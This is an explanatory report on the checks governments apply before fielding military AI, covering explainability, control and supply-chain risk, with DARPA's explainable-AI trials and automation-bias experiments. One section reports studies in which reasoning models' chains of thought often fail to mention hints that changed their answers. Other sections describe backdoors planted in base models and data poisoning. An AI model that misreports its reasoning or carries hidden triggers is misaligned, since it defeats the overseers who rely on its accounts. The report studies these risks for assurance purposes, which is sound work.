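# What governments require before fielding AI in military and security work: explainability, institutional control and supply-chain risk

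## AI tools in security work and what can be demanded of them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and intercepted messages, plan operations, propose targets, and attack or defend computer networks. Private companies build most of these tools. A government that buys one must answer for what happens in the field, but people outside government chose the training data, wrote the software and understand the product best. The United States depends on private companies by choice. Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since 2025), described the department as "a commercial-first organization" that would rather license software than own it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

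Fielding a system means putting it into operational use, rather than developing or testing it. Before fielding a tool, a government can ask why it produces the outputs it does (explainability), who will be able to stop or change it (institutional control), and who else could have altered it before delivery (supply-chain risk). How much each demand can achieve depends on the kind of tool.

### Four kinds of tool

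*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate about military "AI" in general goes wrong because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another.

An image classifier labels a picture or something in it. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that started in April 2017, grew out of a simple classifier. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that an official paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen every time a specific object came into view. A classifier can mark something that is not there or miss something that is, and a tester with enough labelled pictures can count both kinds of error.

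A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions, while a person makes the decision. Wood and colleagues note that such systems date from the 1970s and that the early ones relied on decision trees people built by hand. Newer systems use machine learning, which replaces handwritten rules with training on data. One example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that came out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user selects a detected object on screen, then compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could strike it. The quality of the result depends on the person as well as the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can turn the human decision into a formality.

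A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The Department of Defense offers several through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were joining it. By late September, the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026). A language model can answer almost any question, so testers cannot list every right answer in advance. Some of its false answers are fluent and plausible.

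An agent is a model with permission to operate other software. It can open files, query a database, fill in a form and send the result, while a person reviews some of the steps or none. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google tool that lets military and civilian staff build their own agents for unclassified work on GenAI.mil. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that there were more than 100,000 of these agents by July. It also describes a pilot in which agents do part of the compliance paperwork that new software needs before it may run on the department's networks. A classifier's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have changed a record or sent a message by the time anyone notices its mistake.

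One product can combine several kinds of AI tools. The Maven Smart System includes computer-vision detections, a ranking of strike options, language-model functions and a studio for building assistants. A single test score for the whole platform would be a poor measure of any one part.

### Why a trained network is hard to explain

Ordinary military software follows instructions that programmers wrote. For example, a radar program might raise an alarm for any aircraft that flies below 300 metres without a transponder signal. Its source code contains those two conditions, and an inspector who has the code can find them, question them and have them changed. Inspection is slow and sometimes impossible in practice, because large programs run to millions of lines and a supplier may refuse to hand over the code, but the rules are written there for an inspector to examine.

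A neural network comes about in another way. Developers start with a great many adjustable numbers, the model weights, set more or less at random. They feed in an example and compare the output with the answer they wanted. For each weight they calculate whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have reduced the error, and they move it that way. Then they repeat this with further examples, often many millions of times, and keep the numbers that result. The arithmetic inside is simple. In a common design each unit takes its inputs x, multiplies each by a weight w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum on if it is positive:

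output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and repeat the calculation, but no single line in the file means "tank". Whatever the network has learned about tanks is spread across a large number of weights, many of which also help it recognise other things. Browne and Bailey, who work at the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, conclude in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that tracing how an input leads to an output "can be functionally impossible". Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to try to find out how it computes its outputs.

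Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the output, while a merely plausible one may not. The distinction matters most for language models, because many of them write a chain of thought, an intermediate text that comes before the answer and reads like a record of reasoning. Separate evidence is needed to show that it is one. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version, settings and people produced a result. It is a weaker requirement than explainability because good record-keeping is enough to meet it, so an agency can have full traceability for a network that nobody can explain.

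Buyers have to test a neural network because no one can predict its behaviour by reading its weights. Test and evaluation means structured trials that measure whether a system works as required under stated conditions, but the results may not hold under other conditions. The Department of Defense has long graded new technology on a nine-point scale of Technology Readiness Levels, designed mainly for hardware. Browne and Bailey point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their example is a target recogniser that does well in clear weather and badly in fog. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already judged the testing methods for older systems insufficient for AI in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, part of a 2021 report to the US government. The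 department's testing office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become hard for many AI components and that the methods "are still emerging".

### From purchase to use

The process for bringing an AI system into service varies by country and by type of system, such as a missile or a chatbot. It usually includes a requirement, a contract, a test, an authorisation, a period of monitoring and eventual withdrawal, with different people making the decisions at each stage. The American process is the best documented, and Congress and the department have just overhauled its early stages.

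The requirement states what the tool has to do. A new joint process for setting requirements replaced the old one on January 15, 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported that the new process gives the individual services more authority and ties requirements more directly to funding. So the Army, for example, now has more say over what an Army tool must do, and the role of a central council has changed.

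A contracting officer signs the contract, but responsibility for the purchase lies with a portfolio acquisition executive, who manages a whole group of programmes. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* presents giving these executives responsibility as a way to speed up decisions. The department's plan also lets them adjust requirements as mission needs change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. That flexibility is useful for software, but it may also let an official under pressure to deliver relax a requirement that a product has failed to meet.

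The contract determines what the government may later see of a model and do with it. Browne and Bailey want clauses on performance and data rights so that the military does not end up with an opaque model it cannot update or inspect. Contracts can also let the supplier limit how a model is used, whereas an "any lawful use" clause lets the government use it for any purpose the law permits. Stanley said in September that newer purchasing routes had cut the time needed to choose a vendor from months to "single-digit days". This speed benefits the buyer but probably leaves less time to negotiate access and inspection.

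Testing comes in two forms. Developmental testing finds faults while engineers can still fix them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this testing. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary users under realistic conditions. The department's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), approved by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets the rules for operational testing of AI. Testers report what they find, and acquisition officials and commanders decide whether the system is good enough.

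For software, authorisation mainly means an "authority to operate", in which a designated official accepts the remaining security risk and lets the product run on a network. Stanley called this a bottleneck and said the path from first announcement to authority to operate "could be 18 months". Because the approval covers the safety of the network and does not establish that the tool's advice is sound, a commander still has to decide whether to rely on the tool for a particular task.

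After fielding, the programme office and the units that use the tool share responsibility for monitoring it. Retraining can change a model, and its performance can drift as conditions move away from the training data, so a system that was ready when approved can become what Browne and Bailey call "un-ready". They ask for version control, continuous monitoring, a way for operators to report faults, and a fallback or "kill switch". The 2021 commission added that developers must build monitoring tools into their systems, and found that agencies had trouble observing their own systems.

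Withdrawing an AI tool can take as little as a commander's order to stop using it. At the other extreme, agencies can exclude its supplier under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that 41 U.S.C. 4713, a section of the act, lets agencies exclude risky suppliers both as main contractors and as subcontractors. An agency may have the power to remove a model but still find it hard to replace. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Emil Michael, the Department of War's technology chief, said he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily" on classified networks, because each takes a lot of work to integrate.

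### The layers of the supply chain

A finished AI tool is built on the products of many organisations. A hidden function in a chip, or a cut in chip deliveries, affects everything that depends on the chips. Operators of the data centres that house the chips may have physical or remote access to the machines and their data. Training data is also vulnerable to data poisoning, which means planting material in it so that the model learns a defect. An outsider can attempt this just by publishing text or pictures that a developer will later collect.

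A developer uses the data to train a base model, the general-purpose model that others adapt. A base model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour or access route that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, a classifier might work normally until a certain pattern appears on the roof of a vehicle. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to try that pattern. The system also includes software packages, many of them written by people outside the project, and any of them can contain malicious code. An integrator joins the parts and connects them to the customer's data. Palantir is the integrator for the Maven Smart System, and it obtains its language models from other firms.

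Updates are the last layer of the supply chain, and they can reopen questions about every earlier one. If a supplier replaces the weights in March, February's test results apply to a model that is no longer in use. An AI bill of materials, which lists the data, base models, software and hardware used to build a system, lets a buyer see what has changed and whom to ask about it, but it doesn't prove that any listed part is sound.

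In ordinary usage, supply-chain risk is the danger that a supplier, component or update makes a system fail, leak or act against its user. US statutes define it more narrowly, and their definitions differ. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, one military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers what an "adversary" might do to a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers sabotage, unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation by "any person". The wording matters because whether a supplier without hostile intent can count as a risk became a central issue in the lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense. That dispute also involved the demands for explainability and institutional control.

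### Three demands and a test for them

Explainability means being able to tell why a system produced a particular output. A good explanation helps an analyst decide whether to believe that output, but it does not give anyone the power to switch the system off. It can also be entirely accurate even when an intruder has altered the model.

Institutional control concerns who can stop or change the tool. A commander can have that power even if nobody understands how the classifier works. But the power does little good if the people who hold it cannot tell when to use it, or if automation bias keeps them from checking whether they need to.

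Supply-chain assessment is meant to identify who else could have altered the tool. A hostile supplier's hand-written rules may be fully readable while another component of the tool sends data abroad, and a model from a trusted source can still misjudge fog. Evidence that a tool meets one demand therefore does not show that it meets another, though a single contract term, such as a right to refuse updates, may help meet two of them.

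All this is part of assurance, the evidence and procedures a buyer uses to check that a system does what its supplier claims and nothing it should not. The 2021 commission adopted the principle, from an international engineering standard, that greater dependence on a system calls for stronger grounds for confidence in it. Browne and Bailey give the example of a 5 percent error rate, which may be tolerable in a tool that makes recommendations and intolerable in one that controls a lethal weapon.

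A requirement is usable if someone can check it and if failing it has a consequence. "The system shall be explainable" meets neither condition. An invented clause for an image classifier that meets both might require it to find 95 percent of the vehicles in 2,000 images taken in fog, which the supplier has never seen. Government testers would run the trial, and the tool would not be authorised if it scored below that figure. The figure is open to dispute, but it would be clear whether the tool had passed. Browne and Bailey's proposal attaches a consequence, since each system would have to pass five gates before deployment (alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness). But the gates can't yet be fully checked, because the thresholds are mostly still to be set, and Browne and Bailey admit that how much alignment is enough is partly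 a value judgment.

Control and origin suit this test fairly well. An inspector can order an unannounced drill and time how long the duty officer takes to cut off an agent's access. A technician can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, compare it with that of the version that passed the trials, and block the file if the two differ. This detects a file substituted after testing, but not a backdoor that was there from the start. Both checks require access to logs and files, and under a licence the department has that access only if the contract grants it.

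Explanations are harder to check. To confirm that an explanation is faithful, an examiner would need to know independently what caused the output, which is usually unknown for a large network. A buyer can more easily measure whether people who see the explanation catch more of the system's errors than people who do not, though this requires user trials.

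## Explanations tested on users: the US explainable AI programme

The US government has paid for large-scale user trials of explanations. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Department of Defense, invited bids for a programme on explainable AI (XAI). In its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA sought machine-learning techniques and explanations that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" is the most important word, because an analyst gains nothing from trusting a classifier more if that trust extends to its mistakes.

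### What DARPA set out to buy

Eleven research teams began building explainable systems in May 2017. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. Gunning and Aha describe two test problems in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. In data analysis, software searches a mass of video, pictures and text and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who decides which to report and which to pursue. Such software raises many false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out. In autonomy, an operator sends drones or vehicles on simulated missions. The software explains their behaviour afterwards so that the operator can decide which tasks to hand over next time. Five teams worked on data analysis alone, three on autonomy alone and three on both.

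Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation helped, though they write that an automatic score would have been convenient. The evaluators planned to measure whether users found an explanation clear and useful, could predict what the system would do next, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should. A team could earn extra credit if users could find and correct the system's errors. Each team was to test its system with full, partial and no explanations, and to test an ordinary unexplainable system as a control. Comparing the same system with and without explanations is the essential part, because a more accurate model could otherwise make its explanations seem helpful.

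*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the programme, which ended in 2021. DARPA had planned to set the teams common problems in the second phase, but dropped the idea so that they could explore more kinds of task. As a result, the programme did not compare the methods directly and produced no ranking that a buyer could use. The psychology team had also hoped to build a computational model of how people understand explanations, but this proved "a bridge too far", and the team delivered descriptive models instead.

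About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. So most of the evidence probably comes from people who have never done intelligence work.

Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, lists its main results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but they performed better only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, though the effort of reading them could also make people perform worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, so a buyer cannot tell from his list how many more errors an analyst would catch with explanations. The finding about preference is the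 least useful to a buyer, since people can like an explanation that does not help them.

One of the medical studies shows that users can do better on one of DARPA's measures than on another. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained its reading of a chest scan by displaying similar scans. Radiologists who used it had a good mental model of the software, but they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung, so they still needed other evidence about the patient.

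User testing has not become routine since then. A study reported by MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that developers of explainable AI often do not test their methods on people. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of the field, found no common, precise definition of a good explanation and noted that most work relies on researchers' intuition.

### How a saliency map and a surrogate model work

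A saliency map is an overlay on an image, brightest where the input mattered most to the classifier's output. To make a simple one, a program runs the image through the network and records the score for a label such as "tank". It then calculates how much that score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and sets the brightness of each pixel on the map by the size of the effect. Training uses a similar calculation, but for changes to the network's weights instead of the pixels.

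A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. A program makes many copies of the image with different parts hidden and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a short formula to those scores, usually giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The user sees the formula or a list of the parts that contribute most to its result. DARPA called this approach "model induction". It works on a classifier that the buyer can query but whose internals the buyer cannot inspect.

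An invented tank recogniser shows what each method does. Suppose that it uses only two inputs, the turret (a) and the tracks (b), where 0 means hidden and 1 means fully visible, and that it computes

score = min(1, a + b)

In other words, either part is enough for a full score of 1. The picture shows a tank with both parts in view.

To make the saliency map, the program lowers the turret input from 1 to 0.99. The sum falls from 2 to 1.99, but the score stays at 1. Lowering the tracks input by the same amount also leaves the score at 1. The map therefore shows both parts as dark, although they are the only parts the recogniser uses.

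To build the surrogate, the program tries all four combinations and fits a straight-line formula to them, weighting each equally. The best fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

| Turret | Tracks | Recogniser's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | hidden | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0.25 |

An analyst who reads this formula learns that the turret and the tracks contributed equally, which sounds sensible. A tank behind a low wall, with its tracks hidden, gets the same score as one in full view, but the formula may lead her to expect a lower one. The program did the arithmetic correctly for both explanations, yet they conflict, and neither includes the actual rule that one part is enough.

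With two inputs, anyone can spot the problem by checking all four cases, but a real image has far too many combinations to check. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that an infinite number of explanations can fit the same decision, while only one matches the process that produced it. They call an account built from the outside a "post-hoc rationalisation". In general, the only way to find where such an account differs from how the system works is to keep probing, and the user may be unable to tell it from a true account. A saliency map can show which parts of a picture counted, but not how the classifier used them.

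### Maps that hardly depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a way to detect one kind of unfaithful map. It starts from a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The slope-based explanation of this model is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. A large network's map should also change with its weights, because a map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned.

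The experimenters therefore replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. In some runs they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, and in others they randomised successive layers until no trained weights remained. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. In a separate test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "tank", and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

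Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, their maps were independent of both the model's weights and its training data, although both methods had scored well on other measures of quality. A map can look coherent just by following the edges in the picture, so someone who sees a neatly outlined tank is likely to assume that the network picked out the tank. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines, produces such a map with no connection to the classifier's decision.

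*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the earlier verdicts on particular methods, finding that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. A method's published results are therefore weak evidence about a particular product, and a buyer would do better to run the test on the delivered model with its own images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to models that find objects within a scene, which is closer to what most military image tools do.

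Passing the test proves only that the map depends on the weights. The dark map from the hypothetical tank recogniser would pass, because different weights would give different slopes, but it would still mislead the analyst.

### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop trying to explain black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it, and that any other explanation would be wrong for some inputs without the user knowing which. She also disputed the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

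Her case is strong for tabular data whose columns have meaningful names. A tool that predicts helicopter breakdowns could be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about oil temperature, vibration and hours flown. A mechanic could follow the branch that led to a warning and object to one of the questions. Sheh and Monteath note that such a tree can also record the training examples behind each rule, which helps an investigator find where else the same fault will appear. Interpretable methods can match black boxes in accuracy on tabular data, according to *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article that draws on recent research.

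For many tasks, nobody has a readable model that works well enough. An image arrives as perhaps a million brightness values, and a rule about any one of them means nothing to a person. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that small trained models may be transparent, but argue that size soon makes a model impossible to understand in practice. Retraining adds to the difficulty because a new version may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes a partial solution, an image classifier designed so that people can trace its output to separate patches of the picture. An analyst can see which patches affected the output, but the calculation within each patch still runs through a trained network.

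DARPA began its programme on the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the results weakened that assumption without overturning it. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in its training. Turek reports that this raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. The gain is small, and the network stayed as opaque as before. Rudin's argument still gives buyers a reasonable default, which is to require a supplier offering a black box for tabular data to show how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

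### What people do with a machine's advice

A faithful explanation still has to improve the user's decisions. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, with an AI adviser about as accurate as the participants. Only some participants saw explanations with the advice. People working with the adviser did better than people or the adviser alone, but seeing explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The tasks and types of explanation differed, which is a good reason not to apply one tool's results to another.

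The largest experiment with a military task did not use explanations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft with some features obscured and decided under time pressure whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

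People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they had advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If so, a short introductory course could leave operators more inclined to follow the machine than no course at all, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

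But changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, which is about what they would get by guessing. Someone who knows he is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It describes the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. For trials in which the advice was wrong, a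 statistical model estimated the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

The cadets were clearly less easily misled, but the reason is uncertain. They had military training and some teaching about AI. They also answered three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and were already much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice against 52 percent for the earlier group. The difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the model could not separate the effect of West Point from the effect of the sort of person who goes there. Cadets also differ from serving officers, who have years of established habits.

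Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that reluctance to use good advice is the more common problem. These figures look too high. The analysis was supposed to cover only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials roughly match the total expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions ≈ 524). Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

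The most useful result for a buyer is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The label made almost no difference to the comparison group. The experimenters had randomised the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, though Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to test results helps officers if the results are sound and apply to the conditions at hand, but otherwise it makes them easier to mislead.

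### What an explanation requirement can secure

Official principles call for less than the word "explainability" suggests. The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Its "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how it was developed and operates, and for methods, data sources and documentation to be open to audit. It does not require a reason for each output. NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability" calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. Neither principle sets a level of understanding or calls for a trial with users. A supplier could therefore add a saliency map that only traces edges and claim that its classifier is now more understandable.

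Good records are enough to satisfy the traceability half. For explanations, the experiments suggest that a contract could require the supplier to run the weight-randomisation test on the delivered model, using government imagery, and withdraw any map that barely changes. The test takes little computation and needs access only to the weights. For tabular data, the contract could require a readable model unless the supplier shows that using one would reduce accuracy enough to matter to the mission.

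Explanations meant for operators should also have to pass a trial with people who do the job. A group of analysts would review the same images, including some that the classifier is known to get wrong, but only half the group would see the explanations. The explanations would pass if the analysts who saw them caught more of the classifier's errors without rejecting more of its correct detections, and did so in the time the job allows. If the explanations fail, the buyer should leave them off the screen, since they take time to read and may make bad advice more persuasive.

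Some of the money may be better spent on giving people other ways to check the output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs against automation bias prompt users to verify a recommendation independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer reviews the footage and sees that the person has no weapon, without learning why the classifier made its mistake. The officer needed the original footage and time to review it, and operators in a targeting cell may have neither.

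Explanations may be more useful to testers, who have time to follow up a suspicious result. Turek reports that, in work under the DARPA programme, people with an explanation tool were better at identifying classifiers with planted backdoors than the automated systems of September 2020 were on their own. They used the tool to guess what might trigger the hidden behaviour, then tried the guess on the classifier. An explanation requirement can therefore ensure that a classifier's explanation method has been screened and its effect on users measured, and it can give testers better leads. But it cannot guarantee that an explanation gives the true reason for a particular detection, so an officer who has to justify a strike will need evidence from outside the classifier.

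## Explaining a large language model: reasoning records and internal inspection

An analyst can compare an image classifier's label with the picture, but an officer who receives a language model's written judgment on a folder of intelligence reports has often not read the reports. Suppose an agency gives a model 40 reports about a port and asks whether an armed group will attack it within a month. The model writes a one-page summary and rates an attack "likely", which the agency's rules define as a probability of about 70 percent.

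The agency could demand seven kinds of evidence about that rating, listed here roughly in order of difficulty.

| Demand | What it shows about the rating | Who can check it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and model version | Which reports, instructions and model produced it | The agency, if it holds the logs | Yes |
| Citations | Which reports support each sentence | Any analyst cleared to read them | Yes, with errors |
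| Calibrated confidence | How often events rated "likely" happen | An agency with enough past cases | Only for frequent events |
| Behavioural tests | How the rating changes when the reports change | The agency or an outside tester | Yes, for the cases tried |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model wrote before the rating | Anyone can read it, but few can test its faithfulness | In part |
| Inspection of internals | Some of the concepts active inside the model | Specialists with the weights | In part |
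| Full causal account | Everything that produced the rating | Nobody | No |

### Logs, citations and odds

A complete log contains the 40 reports, the instructions, the settings, the model version, the output and the user's identity. An investigator can use it to rerun the request and check whether the model gives the same rating. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says agencies should record where their data came from and who has changed it since. It also warns that a model's summary may reveal the contents of reports its user is not cleared to read. A log helps a security officer find such a leak afterwards. These records provide traceability, but not an explanation of why the output was "likely" rather than "unlikely".

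Citations make it easier for the officer to check the evidence. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) describe a system for Brazil's armed forces, not yet built, that would deliver each threat estimate with the chain of evidence supporting it. They call explainability a design requirement, but they ask for justifications that a reader can trace to the data sources, which in practice means good citations. They would measure this by the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain.

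An analyst can check a citation by opening the report. Some citations will be invented, and The Cipher Brief recommends that agencies test for this. Accurate citations can also mislead. A cited report may support the sentence it is attached to without having affected the rating. Several reports may rely on the same informant, or the summary may omit the only report with contrary evidence. A tester can look for omissions by adding an important report to a folder and checking whether the summary mentions it.

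Confidence is calibrated if events rated at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. To check this, the agency needs past ratings whose outcomes it knows. With n such cases, chance alone can move the observed share by roughly

± 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 25 cases, the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way, so a model could easily pass even if the events it rates as 70 percent likely happen only 55 percent of the time. With 400 cases, the margin is about 5 points. An agency may have 400 finished cases of delayed cargo ships, but it will not have 400 attacks on ports. It can use old cases to enlarge the sample only if the model's training data did not already contain the outcomes. A warning can also prevent the attack it predicted, and a simple count would then record the warning as a mistake.

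Behavioural tests don't require known outcomes. A tester changes one thing in the folder and checks whether the model's rating changes. If "likely" becomes "unlikely" whenever report 12 is removed, that report influenced the rating, whether or not the summary cites it. The Cipher Brief's list of tests includes poisoned documents and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a text it will process. These tests provide causal information, but only about the changes testers try. For a folder of 40 reports, removing each one in turn takes 40 runs, removing every pair takes 780, and trying every combination would take about a trillion. Removing one report at a time can also miss the influence of two reports with the same content, because the rating stays the same as long as one of them remains.

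### What the chain of thought leaves out

Many models write a chain of thought before answering. In the port case, a model might write several pages weighing an informant's record against satellite pictures. This looks like the explanation the officer wants, and it takes only a few minutes to read.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such text names what influenced the answer, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and repeats the experiment on other models. The tester puts a multiple-choice question to the model and records its answer. Then the tester asks the same question with a planted hint, such as a claim that a professor favours option B. If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The score is

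faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

For the port, the hint might be a covering note in which an admiral calls an attack likely. Suppose the agency processes 1,000 folders with such a note, and the note changes the rating in 200 of them. At a rate of 25 percent, the reasoning mentions the note in 50 of those cases, and a reviewer who relies on the text misses the other 150. If the reasoning never mentions a note that had no effect, 950 folders contain no mention, and the note changed the rating in 150 of these (16 percent). That is only slightly below the 20 percent share among all 1,000 folders. At the 39 percent rate, the share among folders with no mention falls to 13 percent. A chain of thought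 that doesn't mention the note is therefore weak evidence that the note had no effect. A mention is more useful, because the reviewer can run the folder again without the note.

Young's version tested 12 models whose developers have published the weights. Each model answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, which produced 10,276 switched answers. Faithfulness averaged 69.7 percent and ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Chen and colleagues had found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent link with length across models, so a reviewer should not assume that a detailed account is honest.

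These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, but the two sets are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the standard for an acknowledgment was looser, and that the company serving the model may have updated it between the tests. Because of such updates, an agency needs to log the model version to tell whether two results concern the same model.

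The scoring method also changes the result. Young's main scorer was another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Another method began by searching for key phrases such as "the professor said". For hints that appealed to an expert, the first method gave a faithfulness rate of 53.9 percent and the second gave 97.3 percent. The gap may be so large because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then give other reasons for agreeing with him. A contract that required "90 percent faithful reasoning" would mean little unless it also specified the hints and the scoring rule.

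Models least often acknowledged the kinds of hint that an intelligence office is most likely to supply. They acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 percent of the cases where they switched answers, compared with 79.4 percent when the hint claimed to come from a stolen answer key. An intelligence folder would ordinarily include an admiral's opinion or last week's rating, and nobody would flag either as suspicious.

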